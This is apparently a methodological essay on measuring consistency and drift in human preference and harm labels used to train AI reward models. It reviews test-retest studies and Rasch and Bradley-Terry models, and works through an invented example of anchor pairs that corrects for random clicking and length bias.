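Zhang and Esposito add and subtract scores directly, which works less well near the top of a scale. The typical group of criteria got full marks in more than 90 percent of recordings. Suppose a strict reviewer's log-odds of passing a recording are 1 logit lower than a lenient reviewer's. If the lenient reviewer passes 80 percent of recordings, the strict one passes about 60 percent, a gap of 20 points. If the agent then improves and the lenient reviewer passes 95 percent, the strict one passes about 88 percent. The gap shrinks to about 7 points, although neither reviewer's severity has changed.

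The many-facet Rasch model avoids this by working in logits. It subtracts severity instead of adding it, so strict raters have high values. The basic model gives each rater one severity for all criteria. That would not describe B, who was much stricter than A about latency but barely stricter about conversation structure. An analyst could add a term for each combination of rater and criterion, or fit each criterion separately.

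In their reanalysis of OpenAI's summarization ratings, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model that gives each rater separate category thresholds, so it can distinguish a severe rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe, and Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale for many systems. Agreement between raters was modest. On 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near matches, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy.

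Their evidence about the raters is more secure than their most striking result, that two models trained with human feedback rose above T5 and the human-written summaries. They fitted a separate statistical model to each of the 19 sources of summaries because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the source. The shared raters could have connected the 19 sets of ratings, but separate models let a rater's severity differ from one set to the next. The adjusted rankings therefore depend on all 19 statistical models having the same zero.

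It is also unclear how severity could have changed the rankings so much. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered all the sources' scores by similar amounts. Some of the reordering may come from the separate scales or from how the model treats the raters' thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

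### How much overlap is enough

Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, examined how many raters and tasks two performance tests need to share to be linked. At least two of the three facets (candidates, tasks and raters) must partly overlap. Tests usually share tasks and raters, since sitting both tests burdens candidates and gives them practice. To link the tests, the analyst runs a calibration with fixed item parameters and also fixes the shared raters' severities.

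An earlier guideline asked for at least five shared raters and five shared tasks, without justification. In Uto's simulations, a link counted as accurate if its error was no larger than would be normal for two tests that needed no link. One shared rater and two shared tasks were enough when ten raters scored every answer from 100 candidates whose average ability differed from the first group's by half a standard deviation. Most real projects have far fewer ratings per answer. With 1,000 candidates, 20 raters and only two raters per answer, an accurate link needed at least 12 shared raters and tasks in total, for example seven raters and five tasks.

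Uto also let about half of the shared raters and tasks drift, which raised the number required by one or two of each. These drifts were random and averaged zero, so the results don't cover the case where all the raters become more lenient together.

### Returning raters in the candour study

The developer could also bring back some of the spring raters for the candour study, but shouldn't assume that their standards have stayed the same, because the study is meant to measure any change in those standards. Suppose the autumn round contained only new pairs, and the developer analysed it with the interviewer model. If the returning raters had come to value candour more, the developer would wrongly conclude that the candid answers had improved, because the model holds each returning rater's leaning constant.

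Anchor pairs prevent this mistake, and returning raters can then show how much of a shift comes from a different mix of people. Suppose returning raters make half of the autumn judgments on the anchor pairs. They choose the candid answer 57 percent of the time, up from 55 percent when they judged the same pairs in the spring. If the new raters choose it 73 percent of the time, the autumn total is 65 percent, but most of the ten-point rise comes from recruiting different people. The comparison has to use the returning raters' own spring answers rather than the spring average, because people who come back may have differed from the others all along.

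## Preference and harm labels given twice: how much inconsistency is ordinary

A returning rater who chose the comforting answer about the novel in the spring and the candid one in the autumn may have come to value candour more. She may also have switched for no lasting reason, and might have done the same if asked again the next morning. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to know how often people reverse a choice when their values haven't changed. The usual measure is test-retest agreement, the share of repeated judgments that match the original ones. Few studies of AI data report it, and most of those that do are small.

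### The same people judging the same items

The closest match to the candour study is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), because its participants also chose between two answers to one prompt. The prompts came from their own ChatGPT histories, and a language model had written one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated a total of 75 choices without seeing their earlier ones. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0 percent. Agreement was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

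These figures come from too few choices to be strong evidence. Even if all 75 choices were independent, the overall figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and they are not fully independent because they came from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance, though one would expect such a gap. The researchers still relied on it when they dropped the slight preferences from their data, which left 291 of 673.

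If every participant chose their favoured answer 80 percent of the time, they would make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement of 68 percent can therefore occur without anyone changing their mind. The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as probabilistic in this way, so it predicts frequent reversals even when preferences are stable.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label hate speech again after a delay, in English and German. The researchers expected labels to be less stable when the language changed, but did not find this. Overall, people agreed with themselves significantly less than annotation projects implicitly assume.

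Abercrombie also worked on *Consistency is Key* (2023), the study that counted how few language-technology papers report repeat labels. Its experiment had four tasks with 50 items each. Annotators decided whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. They also judged whether one sentence followed from another (entailment) and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

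| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Annotators changed their own label on 26 percent of items and disagreed with one another on 33 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore be inconsistency within each of them. This is the firmest of these estimates because it rests on 3,200 repeated labels, but those labels came from only 16 people. The researchers also picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary items is probably higher. They found the results remarkably similar to those of the hate speech experiment.

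*Consistency is Key* also proposes interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. If annotators agree with one another at each point in time but not with their earlier selves, the explanation is either a systematic error or a change in values, such as might follow the #MeToo movement. An analyst of anchor items faces the same ambiguity. In the experiment, 9 percent of items fell into this category after two weeks, when a widespread change in values is unlikely. Two researchers then tried to label the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their labels did not explain the agreement rates.

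Agreement tends to fall as the interval between labels grows. *Consistency is Key* cites a 2010 study by Li and others in which people matched words between translated texts, and their consistency declined steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. In 2017, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a similar decline over intervals from minutes to days. Some of the early agreement may come from remembering the first answer. The three-day figure of 68 percent is therefore probably too high for rounds six months apart.

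The only six-month result comes from one person. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of disability organisations rated on a five-point scale how well AI images portrayed their communities. One leader rated some of the images again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, which the researchers call moderate agreement, and most changes were by one point. In several of the examples the researchers describe, the rater lowered a score after noticing a fault, such as a cane used incorrectly. The researchers interpret this as learning, but an essay-scoring programme would also count it as growing severity, and data from one rater can't show how common either is.

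*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data, although on everyday preferences rather than AI answers. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, 160 people rated the same 52 things on a seven-point scale, from spicy food to making sacrifices to help others. Measuring how much ratings ordinarily change requires repeated ratings of fixed items like these. The participants are also suitable, since 139 of them reported jobs in data annotation or AI training.

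Li and colleagues used the study mainly to estimate how often life events change preferences. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. For 17.5 percent of 470 events that had happened or were under way, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points.

That figure includes ordinary inconsistency. If each rating had an independent 13 percent chance of moving three points for no reason, about the same share of events would qualify. In the qualifying events, an average of 2.6 ratings moved, somewhat more than the 2.2 that independent changes would produce. Real effects of events would cause such clustering, but so would a few careless participants. Ratings linked to planned events that were cancelled would help show how much people's answers change without an event.

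### Reversals that cancel out

A group's result can stay the same even when many of its members reverse their labels. Suppose 200 raters judge the pair of answers about the novel in both rounds, and 68 percent of them give the same label both times.

| | Candid in autumn | Comforting in autumn | Total, spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid in spring | 78 | 32 | 110 |
| Comforting in spring | 32 | 58 | 90 |
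| Total, autumn | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Sixty-four people have switched, 32 in each direction, so the candid share is 55 percent both times. The noisy team of essay raters also changed many scores without changing the average.

McNemar's test checks whether the switches are balanced. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice and compares *b*, the number who switched one way, with *c*, the number who switched the other way:

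χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's statistic is 0 here. Now suppose that 42 people switched to the candid answer and only 22 to the comforting one. Agreement is still 68 percent, but the candid share has risen from 55 to 65 percent. McNemar's statistic is now 20²/64, or 6.25. If switches in both directions were equally likely, it would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The ten-point increase has a margin of error of about eight points. The margin would be almost ten points if each round had used a different group of 200 people.

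Changing the instrument can cause far more lopsided switching. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had a language model compare the same 500 pairs of answers twice, changing only the format in which it gave its verdict. The model gave the same verdict both times on 47.2 percent of the pairs. It switched from the first answer to the second in 146 cases and from the second to the first in only 3 (McNemar statistic 137). The low agreement rate alone would not have revealed this bias.

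McNemar's test can't show why the switches were unbalanced, and a result of 0 doesn't prove that everyone's values stayed the same, since some raters may have come to value candour more and others less. The developer can look for such changes by asking raters to repeat a few anchor pairs within the spring round, several days after first judging them. If agreement is 68 percent after a few days and about the same after six months, ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain the switches. If agreement falls to 55 percent by the autumn, ordinary inconsistency doesn't fully explain them, even if the group's share hasn't changed. The additional switches could come from changed values, but also from fading memory of the first answers or a change to the page.

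### Different people judging the same pairs

New annotation rounds usually bring new raters, so the developer also needs to know how much results differ between groups of people. Jha compared crowdworkers with experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. He focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, so he needed no rule for breaking ties. The crowd and expert labels differed on 23.6 percent of these pairs, and on 9.2 percent the two groups chose opposite winners.

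Despite these differences, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. In MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, Jha found that the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 comparable items, but their rankings again matched.

Two pairs of people from a single population will sometimes reach opposite verdicts, so the reversals on individual items don't establish that crowdworkers and experts have different standards. If every annotator chose the more popular answer 82 percent of the time and nobody declared a tie, both pairs would agree internally but choose opposite winners on about 9 percent of the items that passed Jha's filter. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts judging an item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Some separate evidence of a real difference comes from three language models that Jha tested as judges, which all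 agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

The matching rankings are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Each model's win rate averages many judgments, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Even so, switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The order stayed the same partly by luck, because four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were only 0.8 to 2.9 points (the other was 11.1). Jha estimates that the closest two models had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would move is 86 percent.

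Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, describe another case in which annotators agreed on the total but not on the items. Two researchers marked which uses of "rather than" annoyed them in recent papers on language technology. Each found about one use in ten annoying, but they seldom picked the same ones. Each also found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. The one-in-ten rate alone nearly explains this, since a typical paper has about seven uses, and the chance that at least one of seven is annoying is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent.

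For the same reason, the developer has to examine the anchor pairs one by one. The average can stay the same when labels change in opposite directions, as it did with the lump and the haircut, but a reward model learns from the label on each pair.

Looking at single pairs also makes noise more visible. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer the candid answer in a pair, and the developer compares the majority choices of two groups of 25 raters from the same population. The majorities will differ more than 40 percent of the time. The developer can measure this noise by splitting the spring raters into random halves and counting the pairs where their majorities differ. Only a higher count between spring and autumn groups of the same size would suggest a real change.

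Detecting a change on a single pair takes many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that an evaluation needs about 731 votes to have a 90 percent chance of distinguishing a 56 percent preference from an even split. By a similar calculation, detecting a rise from 55 to 65 percent on one anchor pair takes about 500 different raters in each round.

Lee also analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' answers. For each pair of models, he compared the winning margin in the first 50 votes with the final margin. The rank correlation was 0.93, so the pairs with the largest early margins mostly had the largest final ones. Some of this agreement is automatic if the final margins include the first 50 votes, as they appear to. The visitors and prompts also changed from vote to vote, so the result shows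 that averages for pairs of models are stable, but not whether anyone would judge the same two answers the same way again.

### Testing whether annotators have preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues make the strongest claim about repeated labels. Their paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the full title *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. It sorts annotators' responses into four types:

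| Type | What happens | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The task or the annotator's attention fails | Fix the task or screen annotators |
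| Genuine preference | The response reflects the annotator's values or tastes | Train on it |

The concept of non-attitudes comes from opinion research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, given months apart, were barely related.

To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people answer alike when an item is repeated, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order changes, and when several items concern the same value. They applied the first two checks to existing data, which was difficult because the most widely used preference datasets rarely include two judgments of the same output by one person. Jha had a related problem: in one dataset he considered, no two people saw the same item, and another provides average scores without identifying who gave them. Collecting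 repeats need not add much work. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made up 7 percent of the judgments it collected.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. Both use 100-point scales. They searched for very similar items that the same person had rated and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent (19.9 percent), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

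These rates are uncertain. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 PRISM pairs. Even if every other pair differed by just under 15 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by almost 60 on average to produce that figure, but the identical repeats among them differed by 35. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involve prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered unequal in harm, so many of those ratings should differ.

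In 44 cases examined from PRISM, an annotator had rated exactly the same prompt and answer differently. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

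All 44 cases came from ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but they classify an inconsistency as a non-attitude, rather than a constructed preference, when the content offers no basis for a preference. The person who rated the greeting might have had no opinion, or might have compared it with different answers each time.

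PluriHarms offers a better test of wording, with three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. In the most extreme case, one person rated two prompts about manipulating a nuclear reactor's boron levels at 100 and 0. The prompt rated 100 was a request for a way to override the controls, while the other was for a plan to maximise the reactor's power, which may have sounded more legitimate. Three pairs are also very few, so another three could give quite different results.

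### What happens when inconsistent raters leave

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups, although the abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift after filtering.

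Removing annotators at random would also flip some majorities. If 52 of 100 annotators consider a prompt harmful, dropping 50 of the 100 at random reverses the majority more than a quarter of the time. The 18.6 percent therefore reflects both inconsistency and the smaller number of annotators.

The scale could also partly explain the link between inconsistency and leniency. A rater who finds two equivalent prompts moderately harmful might score them 50 and 70 and count as inconsistent. A stricter rater whose reactions differ just as much might score both 100, the top of the scale, and count as perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic, ideological or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

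Whatever its cause, the link between inconsistency and leniency affects comparisons between rounds. If half of the spring raters were inconsistent and lenient but only a quarter of the autumn raters were, the average harm rating would rise by 3.3 points even if nobody's values had changed. Averaging mostly cancels out random errors in both directions, but it would not remove this difference.

The data support the cautious title. Some annotators do give very different scores to the same or similar material, and developers shouldn't assume that every label records a settled preference. The abstract makes the stronger claim that responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. To support that, researchers would need to give the same people a random sample of ordinary items twice, ideally as choices between two answers, since many reward models learn from such choices. Even then, inconsistency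 would not always mean that someone has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses an answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Such a person would repeat a choice only 62.5 percent of the time, less often than the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

### Consistent answers to different questions

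High test-retest agreement can't rule out a failure of measurement invariance, as Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate with the word "helpful". In the candour study, some raters might always take "the better answer" to mean the one that would help the novelist get published, while others might always take it to mean the one that would make her feel better.

If the autumn round recruited more people who think of publication, the candid share would rise. Returning raters would agree with their earlier labels 100 percent of the time, and McNemar's test would find no switches. We could correctly infer from this that the mix of raters had changed, but we couldn't tell from either result whether the newcomers valued candour more or had understood the question differently.

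Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests for differential item functioning, factor analysis across groups, and interviews about how annotators understand the criteria. If these methods show that raters understand the question in the same way and disagree because of their values, the developer might train separate reward models for different users. If raters interpret the question differently, the developer should first rewrite the instructions.

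## A worked analysis of anchor pairs in two rounds of preference labels

For a better comparison, the developer of the candour study repeats thirty anchor pairs, in three families of ten, in the spring and the autumn, and collects 200 judgments of each pair in each round. The page has no tie button, so raters have to choose one of the two answers. The data in this example are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

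In the value-neutral pairs, both answers are equally long, but one contains a mistake, such as a wrong sum. In the length pairs, both answers have the same content, but one uses many more words. In the value-laden pairs, one answer is candid and the other is comforting.

| Family | Answer counted | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-neutral pairs | Correct | 90% | 82% |
| Length pairs | Longer | 50% | 60% |
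| Value-laden pairs | Candid | 60% | 70% |

The candid share rose by ten points, or 0.44 logits. But the autumn raters also missed more mistakes and chose the longer answer more often, and the analysis has to correct for both. Missed mistakes suggest careless clicking, which pulls every share towards 50 percent and so hides part of any real rise. A preference for longer answers raises the candid share if the candid answers tend to be longer, even among raters who don't care about candour.

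### What cancels in a two-way choice

A rater's choice between answers A and B depends on their strengths and on features that should be irrelevant:

log-odds of A over B = s_A − s_B + position effect + length effect

The rater's severity does not appear because it lowers both strengths equally and cancels out. The developer can therefore hire harsher raters in the autumn without changing the result, but can't learn from pairs alone whether both answers have come to seem worse. Severity does matter if raters also give ratings or have a "both are bad" button.

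In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) include the judge's severity in their model for ratings. Their model for pairs omits severity but includes position, length and each judge's affinity for particular systems. When they fitted both kinds of data together, using GPT-4's judgments in MT-Bench, extra length added 0.16 logits per standard deviation, and answers from GPT-4's own provider gained 0.41 logits. They also estimated the advantage of the second position at about 0.17 logits, although the printed interval includes zero, perhaps because of a misprinted sign. These figures describe a machine judge, so human raters may have quite different biases.

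Katoch and colleagues treat affinity as a bias to remove. A rater's leaning towards candid answers would enter the formula in the same place, but the candour study is meant to measure that leaning. The model can estimate it, though someone has to decide whether to call it a bias.

People also show position effects. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a strong preference for the second of two answers, in both text and audio. Suppose being second adds 0.3 logits to an answer's log-odds of being chosen, and being first subtracts the same amount. A candid answer that would otherwise be chosen 60 percent of the time is then chosen 67 percent of the time in second place and 53 percent in first. If it comes second half the time in the spring but 70 percent of the time in the autumn, its share rises by about three points because of the order alone. The developer avoids this by showing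 each pair equally often in each order in both rounds.

A tie button creates a different problem, because raters differ in how readily they use it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which models experts' comparisons of paintings, uses Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + ν × exp((s_A + s_B)/2))

The parameter ν measures how readily people call a tie. A pair that would otherwise split 60 to 40 gets 48 percent for A and 32 percent for B when ν is large enough to produce 20 percent ties. Dropping the ties restores the 60 percent, whereas counting each tie as half a vote gives 58 percent. With 40 percent ties, the half-vote method would give 56 percent, so an autumn team that only used the button more often would seem less keen on A. Dropping ties is safe only if they come from both sides in proportion to their votes, as Davidson's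 model assumes. In the earlier example, most of the "no preference" responses would otherwise have been votes for the comforting answer, which breaks that assumption.

### Correcting for random choices

Carelessness doesn't fit into the formula for log-odds, because a rater who clicks at random isn't comparing strengths at all. If a share *r* of all choices is random, the observed result is a mixture:

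observed share = (1 − r) × attentive share + r × 0.5

Random choices thus shrink the distance from 50 percent. On the value-neutral pairs, that distance fell from 0.40 to 0.32. If nothing else changed on those pairs, an additional 20 percent of choices were random in the autumn round (1 − 0.32/0.40 = 0.20).

The same 20 percent would have shrunk the other families' distances from 50 percent, so the developer divides those distances by 0.8. This moves the length pairs from 60 percent to 0.5 + 0.10/0.8 = 62.5 percent, and the value-laden pairs from 70 percent to 0.5 + 0.20/0.8 = 75 percent. After the correction, the candid share rises by ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.69 logits, compared with 0.44 before.

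This brings the autumn round to the spring's level of attention, which may not have been perfect either. If every attentive rater can spot the mistakes, 20 percent of the spring choices and 36 percent of the autumn choices were random. Correcting both rounds fully gives candid shares of 62.5 and 81 percent, a rise of 0.96 logits.

The correction assumes that the extra mistakes came from carelessness. The autumn raters might instead be attentive but worse at arithmetic, in which case their choices about candour need no correction. Pairs with mistakes that anyone can see, such as an answer to the wrong question, would help distinguish carelessness from weaker arithmetic.

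Random choices must also be equally common in all three families. This is doubtful, because a rater may check a sum carefully, where an answer can be wrong, and then guess on a matter of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently. If 30 percent of the autumn choices on the length and value-laden pairs were random, the candid share would have risen by 0.89 logits.

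The developer can check this by repeating some value-laden pairs within each round. Political scientists use a similar approach for conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight prominent studies. They closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in individual answers was effectively random noise. In an earlier talk of the same title, King (2024) recommended adding one question to a survey to estimate the noise.

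In the candour study, suppose raters who repeated a value-laden pair in the spring agreed with themselves 82 percent of the time. If a further 20 percent of their choices were random in the autumn, and the random choices were independent, agreement would fall to about 70 percent, because the excess over 50 percent is multiplied by 0.8 twice, once for each choice. If instead the same fifth of raters chose at random every time, agreement would fall only to 76 percent. Agreement that stayed at 82 percent would suggest that raters had become more careless on sums but not on questions of candour.

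The correction also assumes that careless choices are random, with either answer equally likely. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), runs of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9 over successive batches, although one of the three annotators showed a weaker trend. Someone who repeats a label without thinking is not choosing at random. If the order of the two answers is balanced, always clicking the left one has the same effect on the totals as random clicking, but always clicking the longer one does not.

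### Subtracting the length habit

On the length pairs, the corrected share for the longer answer rose from 50 to 62.5 percent, or by 0.51 logits. If the length difference between the candid and comforting answers is as large as in the length pairs, with the candid answers longer, the same habit would have added 0.51 logits to the candid answers. That would leave 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18 logits, equivalent to a rise in the candid share from 60 to 64 percent. If the candid answers have only half that extra length, the habit adds 0.26 logits and 0.44 remains, equivalent to a rise from 60 to 70 percent.

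The best evidence on how length affects human judgments comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to choose between them. The better document was nearly always longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether quality or length explained the lawyers' choices. They then kept the excellent documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve returning lawyers made 300 new comparisons, matched to ones they had already judged. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

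To split the result, Yang and colleagues assume that length helps the longer document as much as it hurts the shorter one. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, the two results are:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the results, or 13.3 points, and Q is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage. This estimate is imprecise, as the 95 percent interval for the remaining share is 6 to 57 percent. The longer versions may also have contained useful analysis or lost quality in the rewriting. Some lawyers may have recognised the excellent documents, which were unchanged.

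Another of their results gives a reason to doubt the assumption that half the extra length has half the effect. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the document that was both better and longer 64 percent of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66 percent when it was largest, with no clear trend. If raters respond mainly to which answer is longer, the size of the difference matters little, and the developer should subtract the full 0.51 logits even when the candid answers are only slightly longer.

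The subtraction also assumes that length affects raters' choices equally in both families. Raters have little else to go on in a length pair, because the content is equal, but a rater with a strong view about candour may hardly notice length in a value-laden pair. The length habit would then explain less of the rise, and more than 0.18 logits would remain.

Length may also be part of what people value. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer even when they weren't safer, which looks like a bias. But a rater who wants to know exactly why the novel drags has a reason to prefer the longer criticism, so subtracting the effect of length would also remove some of the demand for candour.

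Finally, the preference for length may not be the only one that changed. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects votes on chatbot answers, warns that confidence, emojis, a conversational tone and the opening of an answer can also win votes. If the candid answers sound more confident and the autumn raters like confidence more, the 0.18 logits may also include the effect of that preference.

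### One habit that explains two changes

The analysis so far treats random clicking and the taste for length as separate changes. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose a model that can combine them. With some probability the rater compares the two items, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise an irrelevant feature drives the choice:

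P(A over B) = w × P(A over B on the merits) + (1 − w) × P(A over B on irrelevant features)

The model estimates *w* and the influence of each feature separately for every rater. This makes better use of the data than discarding biased raters, since a rater who chooses by position only when tired still gives useful answers the rest of the time.

Suppose that in 20 percent of cases, autumn raters took the longer answer, or flipped a coin if both were equally long. The value-neutral pairs would fall to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent, and the length pairs would rise to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 percent. Both figures match the table, so one change in behaviour, rather than two, would explain them. If the candid answer is always the longer one, this habit contributes 20 points of the observed 70 percent. The other 50 points come from the 80 percent of choices that raters made on the merits, so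 they chose the candid answer in 62.5 percent of those. That is a rise of only 0.11 logits from 60 percent.

The developer could distinguish the two explanations by adding value-neutral pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. If raters had chosen the correct answer in 90 percent of these pairs in the spring, the single habit would lower that share to 72 percent in the autumn, while random clicking and a separate, general pull towards length would together lower it to about 78 percent.

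| Assumption about the autumn round | Rise in support for candour that remains |
|---|---|
| No added random choices, full length effect | 0.04 logits |
| 20% of choices go to the longer answer without a comparison | 0.11 |
| 20% random choices, full length effect | 0.18 |
| 30% random choices on length and value-laden pairs, full length effect | 0.31 |
| 20% random choices, half the length effect | 0.44 |

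Sampling error widens this range. Even if all 2,000 judgments in each family and round were independent, the estimate of 0.18 would have a margin of error of about 0.22 logits, because it combines six noisy percentages, and the estimate of 0.44 would have a margin of about 0.19. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the estimate reflects more than chance if the length effect is only half as large, but not if it is full size.

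### A guideline that redefines harm

Now suppose the autumn guidelines added a sentence saying that an answer harms users if it leaves them with false hopes. Raters who follow it will choose the candid answer more often. The sentence doesn't concern arithmetic or length, so only the labels on the value-laden pairs will change, and those on the other two families will not. The same pattern would appear if raters had come to value candour more.

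The whole method fails in this case because the guideline affects the same choices as the value under study, and value-neutral and length pairs can reveal only changes that affect those pairs. All of the remaining 0.18 logits could come from that one sentence, and the item-drift statistics would not show it if all ten value-laden pairs moved together.

Whether the shift is a problem for the developer depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment. It cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which tended to reject applicants who agreed with the designers less than 75 percent of the time. A developer who uses annotators in this way would welcome the shift, because it shows they are applying the new rule. But a developer who wants to know whether the public has come to value candour would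 wrongly conclude from the same data that it has.

A bridge study can separate the guideline's effect from the other causes by randomly giving half the autumn raters the spring instructions. If both halves choose the candid answer 70 percent of the time, the new sentence has no visible effect. If the new sentence caused all of the remaining 0.18 logits, the raters with the spring instructions would choose the candid answer only 67 percent of the time, because the random choices and the length habit would also affect them.

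The developer would need about 4,100 independent judgments in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 67 and 70 percent. It also has to assign instructions by person, because someone who has read the new definition of harm can't forget it for the next pair. For the same reason, the half with the old instructions should not include people who have already worked under the new ones.

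The developer can also compare the randomised halves to see whether the new guidelines changed how attentive raters were. If the new guidelines are three pages longer, raters using them may tire and miss more mistakes on the value-neutral pairs. As with any bridge study, a difference between these raters and the spring raters could still come from a change in the mix of people.

### How preference pairs age

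An anchor pair can stop working even if the developer never changes it. The simplest cause is a fact that has gone out of date. Suppose one of the ten value-neutral pairs is about who holds a public office, and an election changes the answer over the summer. Informed raters now choose the answer that the developer still counts as wrong, and the pair's score drops from 90 to 10 percent. If the other nine pairs stay at 90 percent, the family average falls from 90 to 82 percent, exactly as in the table. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that a fifth of the autumn choices were random and adjust the other families for carelessness that didn't exist.

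The developer should therefore look at each pair's score before averaging. Careless labeling lowers the scores on all ten pairs, whereas an outdated fact lowers the score on one pair by a lot. Pairs that test sums or spelling also stay valid longer than pairs that depend on who holds an office, current prices or the latest version of a product.

Raters who have used better AI systems since the first round may now find both replies to the novelist clumsy. If both seem equally clumsy, raters may care less about which they choose, and the candid share will drift towards 50 percent. The value-neutral pairs won't reveal this, because a wrong sum is still wrong however dated the writing. If only the comforting reply seems dated, the candid share will rise instead. The developer could ask some raters to judge how well written each reply is, rather than which they prefer, and retire the pair if the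 difference between their ratings has changed between rounds.

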